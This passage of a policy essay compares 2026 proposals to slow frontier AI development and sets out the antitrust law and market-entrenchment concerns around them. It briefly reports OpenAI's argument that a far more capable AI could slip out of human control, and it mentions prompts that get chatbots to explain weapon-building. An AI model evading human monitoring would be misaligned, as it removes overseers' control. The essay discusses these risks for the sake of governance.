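| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic, for evaluators. Others if they agree or governments require it | The rate of AI progress, with industry-wide limits still to agree | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report it |
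| White House Accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing about speed | Internal teams, outside auditors, board committees | No penalty |
| Amodei, November | Every frontier developer, by law | Models that pass capability thresholds, and the use of new models in research | Public agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Regulators can block training, release or internal use |
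| OpenAI, November | Developers that agree | How far AI surpasses people | Unspecified | Unspecified |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the statement mostly builds trust. If a developer knows that its rivals' senior staff also want the option to slow down, it has a little more reason to think its rivals would use that option.

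Amodei's September essay went further by committing Anthropic to one step immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours. A company can easily agree that everyone should slow down, because it doesn't have to slow down until the others have accepted the details.

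Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up internal controls for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves open whether to turn these steps into law, and it doesn't require the companies to publish the audits.

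In Gan's model, if audits pushed every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, without a limit on speed, developers would put the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety spending under a common rule. The comparison probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period and so reserve no computing power for them. Real companies need that income, so audits might reduce the danger by more than they do in Gan's model.

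In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law, rather than a promise, for frontier developers only. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and when they released it. A developer with a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build later ones, except for safety work. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the law.

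Of the five, this comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model, although the waiting period alone would slow a race only moderately. If four much more capable models appeared during the 18 months, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most eight to twelve months, and less if researchers kept working with the older models. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule with a delay of up to twelve months still leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. The effect of Amodei's law would therefore depend mostly on the thresholds.

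OpenAI published its proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Greg Brockman argue that an AI system that became far more intelligent than people could slip out of control even if it shared human values. They want limits that rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

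OpenAI proposes measuring progress with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. But models divide text into pieces differently, which affects their scores. If two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one divides it into 20 pieces and the other into 25, the first could have a perplexity of 10 and the second about 6.3. The second would look much better only because it divides the passage into more pieces. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character on the same passages, but they would have to agree on the passages and keep them out of the training data.

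Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI has promised to publish them even though competitors could learn from them. Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a shared one, which would help most if an evaluator could run it on unreleased models, where a secret advance would first appear.

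The main difference between the two November proposals is that OpenAI's relies on developers to agree on limits, while Amodei wants the law to impose them. A developer that refused to join OpenAI's agreement could continue without slowing down, and its refusal would put pressure on the others to leave.

### Sharing safety information and restricting output

Agreements between competitors can break the law even if they make AI safer. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which compares their harms and benefits to competition. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in a comment to the US antitrust agencies that whether competitors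 coordinate at all matters much less than whether their collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation.

Agreements among companies to delay more capable AI models raise significant antitrust issues because critics can describe them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. If developers agree not to train a more capable model before June, for example, customers have to wait for a better product, and none of the developers is free to offer it sooner. By contrast, if one developer warns its rivals about a prompt that makes chatbots explain how to build a weapon, each can fix its own chatbot and still release its next model whenever it likes, so customers get safer products and lose nothing.

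Some agreements fall between slowing down and sharing safety work. If companies adopt the same safety test, they still compete, because each can release its model as soon as the model passes. But if they choose a test that none of them can pass for a year, the effect is much like an agreed pause. Even a discussion of safety could raise antitrust concerns if it revealed release dates or prices.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that the rule of reason doesn't let competitors defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A pacing agreement differs in many ways, but developers who told a court that competition made AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

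Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to talk about safety, while Amodei asked for a narrow one. They may both be right. Several experts told The Indian Express that American authorities have long accepted that companies may share information about cybersecurity. But Amodei also wants companies to discuss limits on the pace of development, which is much closer to an agreement on output.

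Uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation, because a company may avoid a useful conversation if it fears years of litigation. An earlier article in Lawfare proposes safe harbours, which are legal protections for specified kinds of cooperation. There are several possible remedies:

- The antitrust agencies could publish guidance on what developers may share, or review a particular plan in advance.
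- Companies could use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the rule of reason. Holland & Knight warns that it offers only partial protection.
- Congress could exempt specified safety work, on condition that officials attend the meetings and that the companies don't discuss prices or customers.
- Congress could set the limits itself, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with one another.

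The last of these avoids most of the antitrust problem, but it requires Congress to act. Until then, developers can still legally slow down on their own, share reports of dangerous flaws and give evaluators access. An exemption for joint limits on development speed is harder to justify because it would remove a legal obstacle without making anyone slow down, and companies might use the same meetings to settle matters unrelated to safety.

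### Whether limits would protect the largest companies

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Regulation could keep out new competitors, and an exemption could let existing companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which goes considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

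Rules that are expensive to follow can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but one with $40 million would spend half its revenue on it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such burdens would stifle new companies. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. By its account, METR gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties don't prove that an evaluator would overlook a problem, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can also replace it. It would be better for a regulator or a fund financed by the whole industry to pay evaluators.

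One reply from Anthropic's side, archived by the newsletter The Code, is that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. The California law that Anthropic supported exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, and Anthropic would like pacing to slow the best models without restraining developers that are catching up. Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead and a limit halves its speed. Over the next year, the leader makes six months' progress while a follower at full speed makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to six months. A company that mainly wanted to keep its technical lead would be unwise to ask for such a limit.

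The leader might still profit, because it would save money on training and worry less about another leader overtaking it. If the follower also had to slow down when it reached the frontier, it could catch up but never get ahead, and the established companies would keep the advantage of their existing customers. Gan chooses the common rule to maximise the developers' combined payoff, so in the model the developers benefit from it, and it also makes everyone else safer.

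How much a limit protects the leading developers from competition depends on its details. A rule that applies by capability and exempts small developers protects them less than a licence that every developer must buy. Their protection also depends on whether a newcomer can pass the frontier by proving that its model is safer, and whether the leaders help write the test. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." A public agency could meet much of his objection by setting the thresholds itself and publishing its reasons, though it would probably still need the leading developers' help to understand the models it was regulating.
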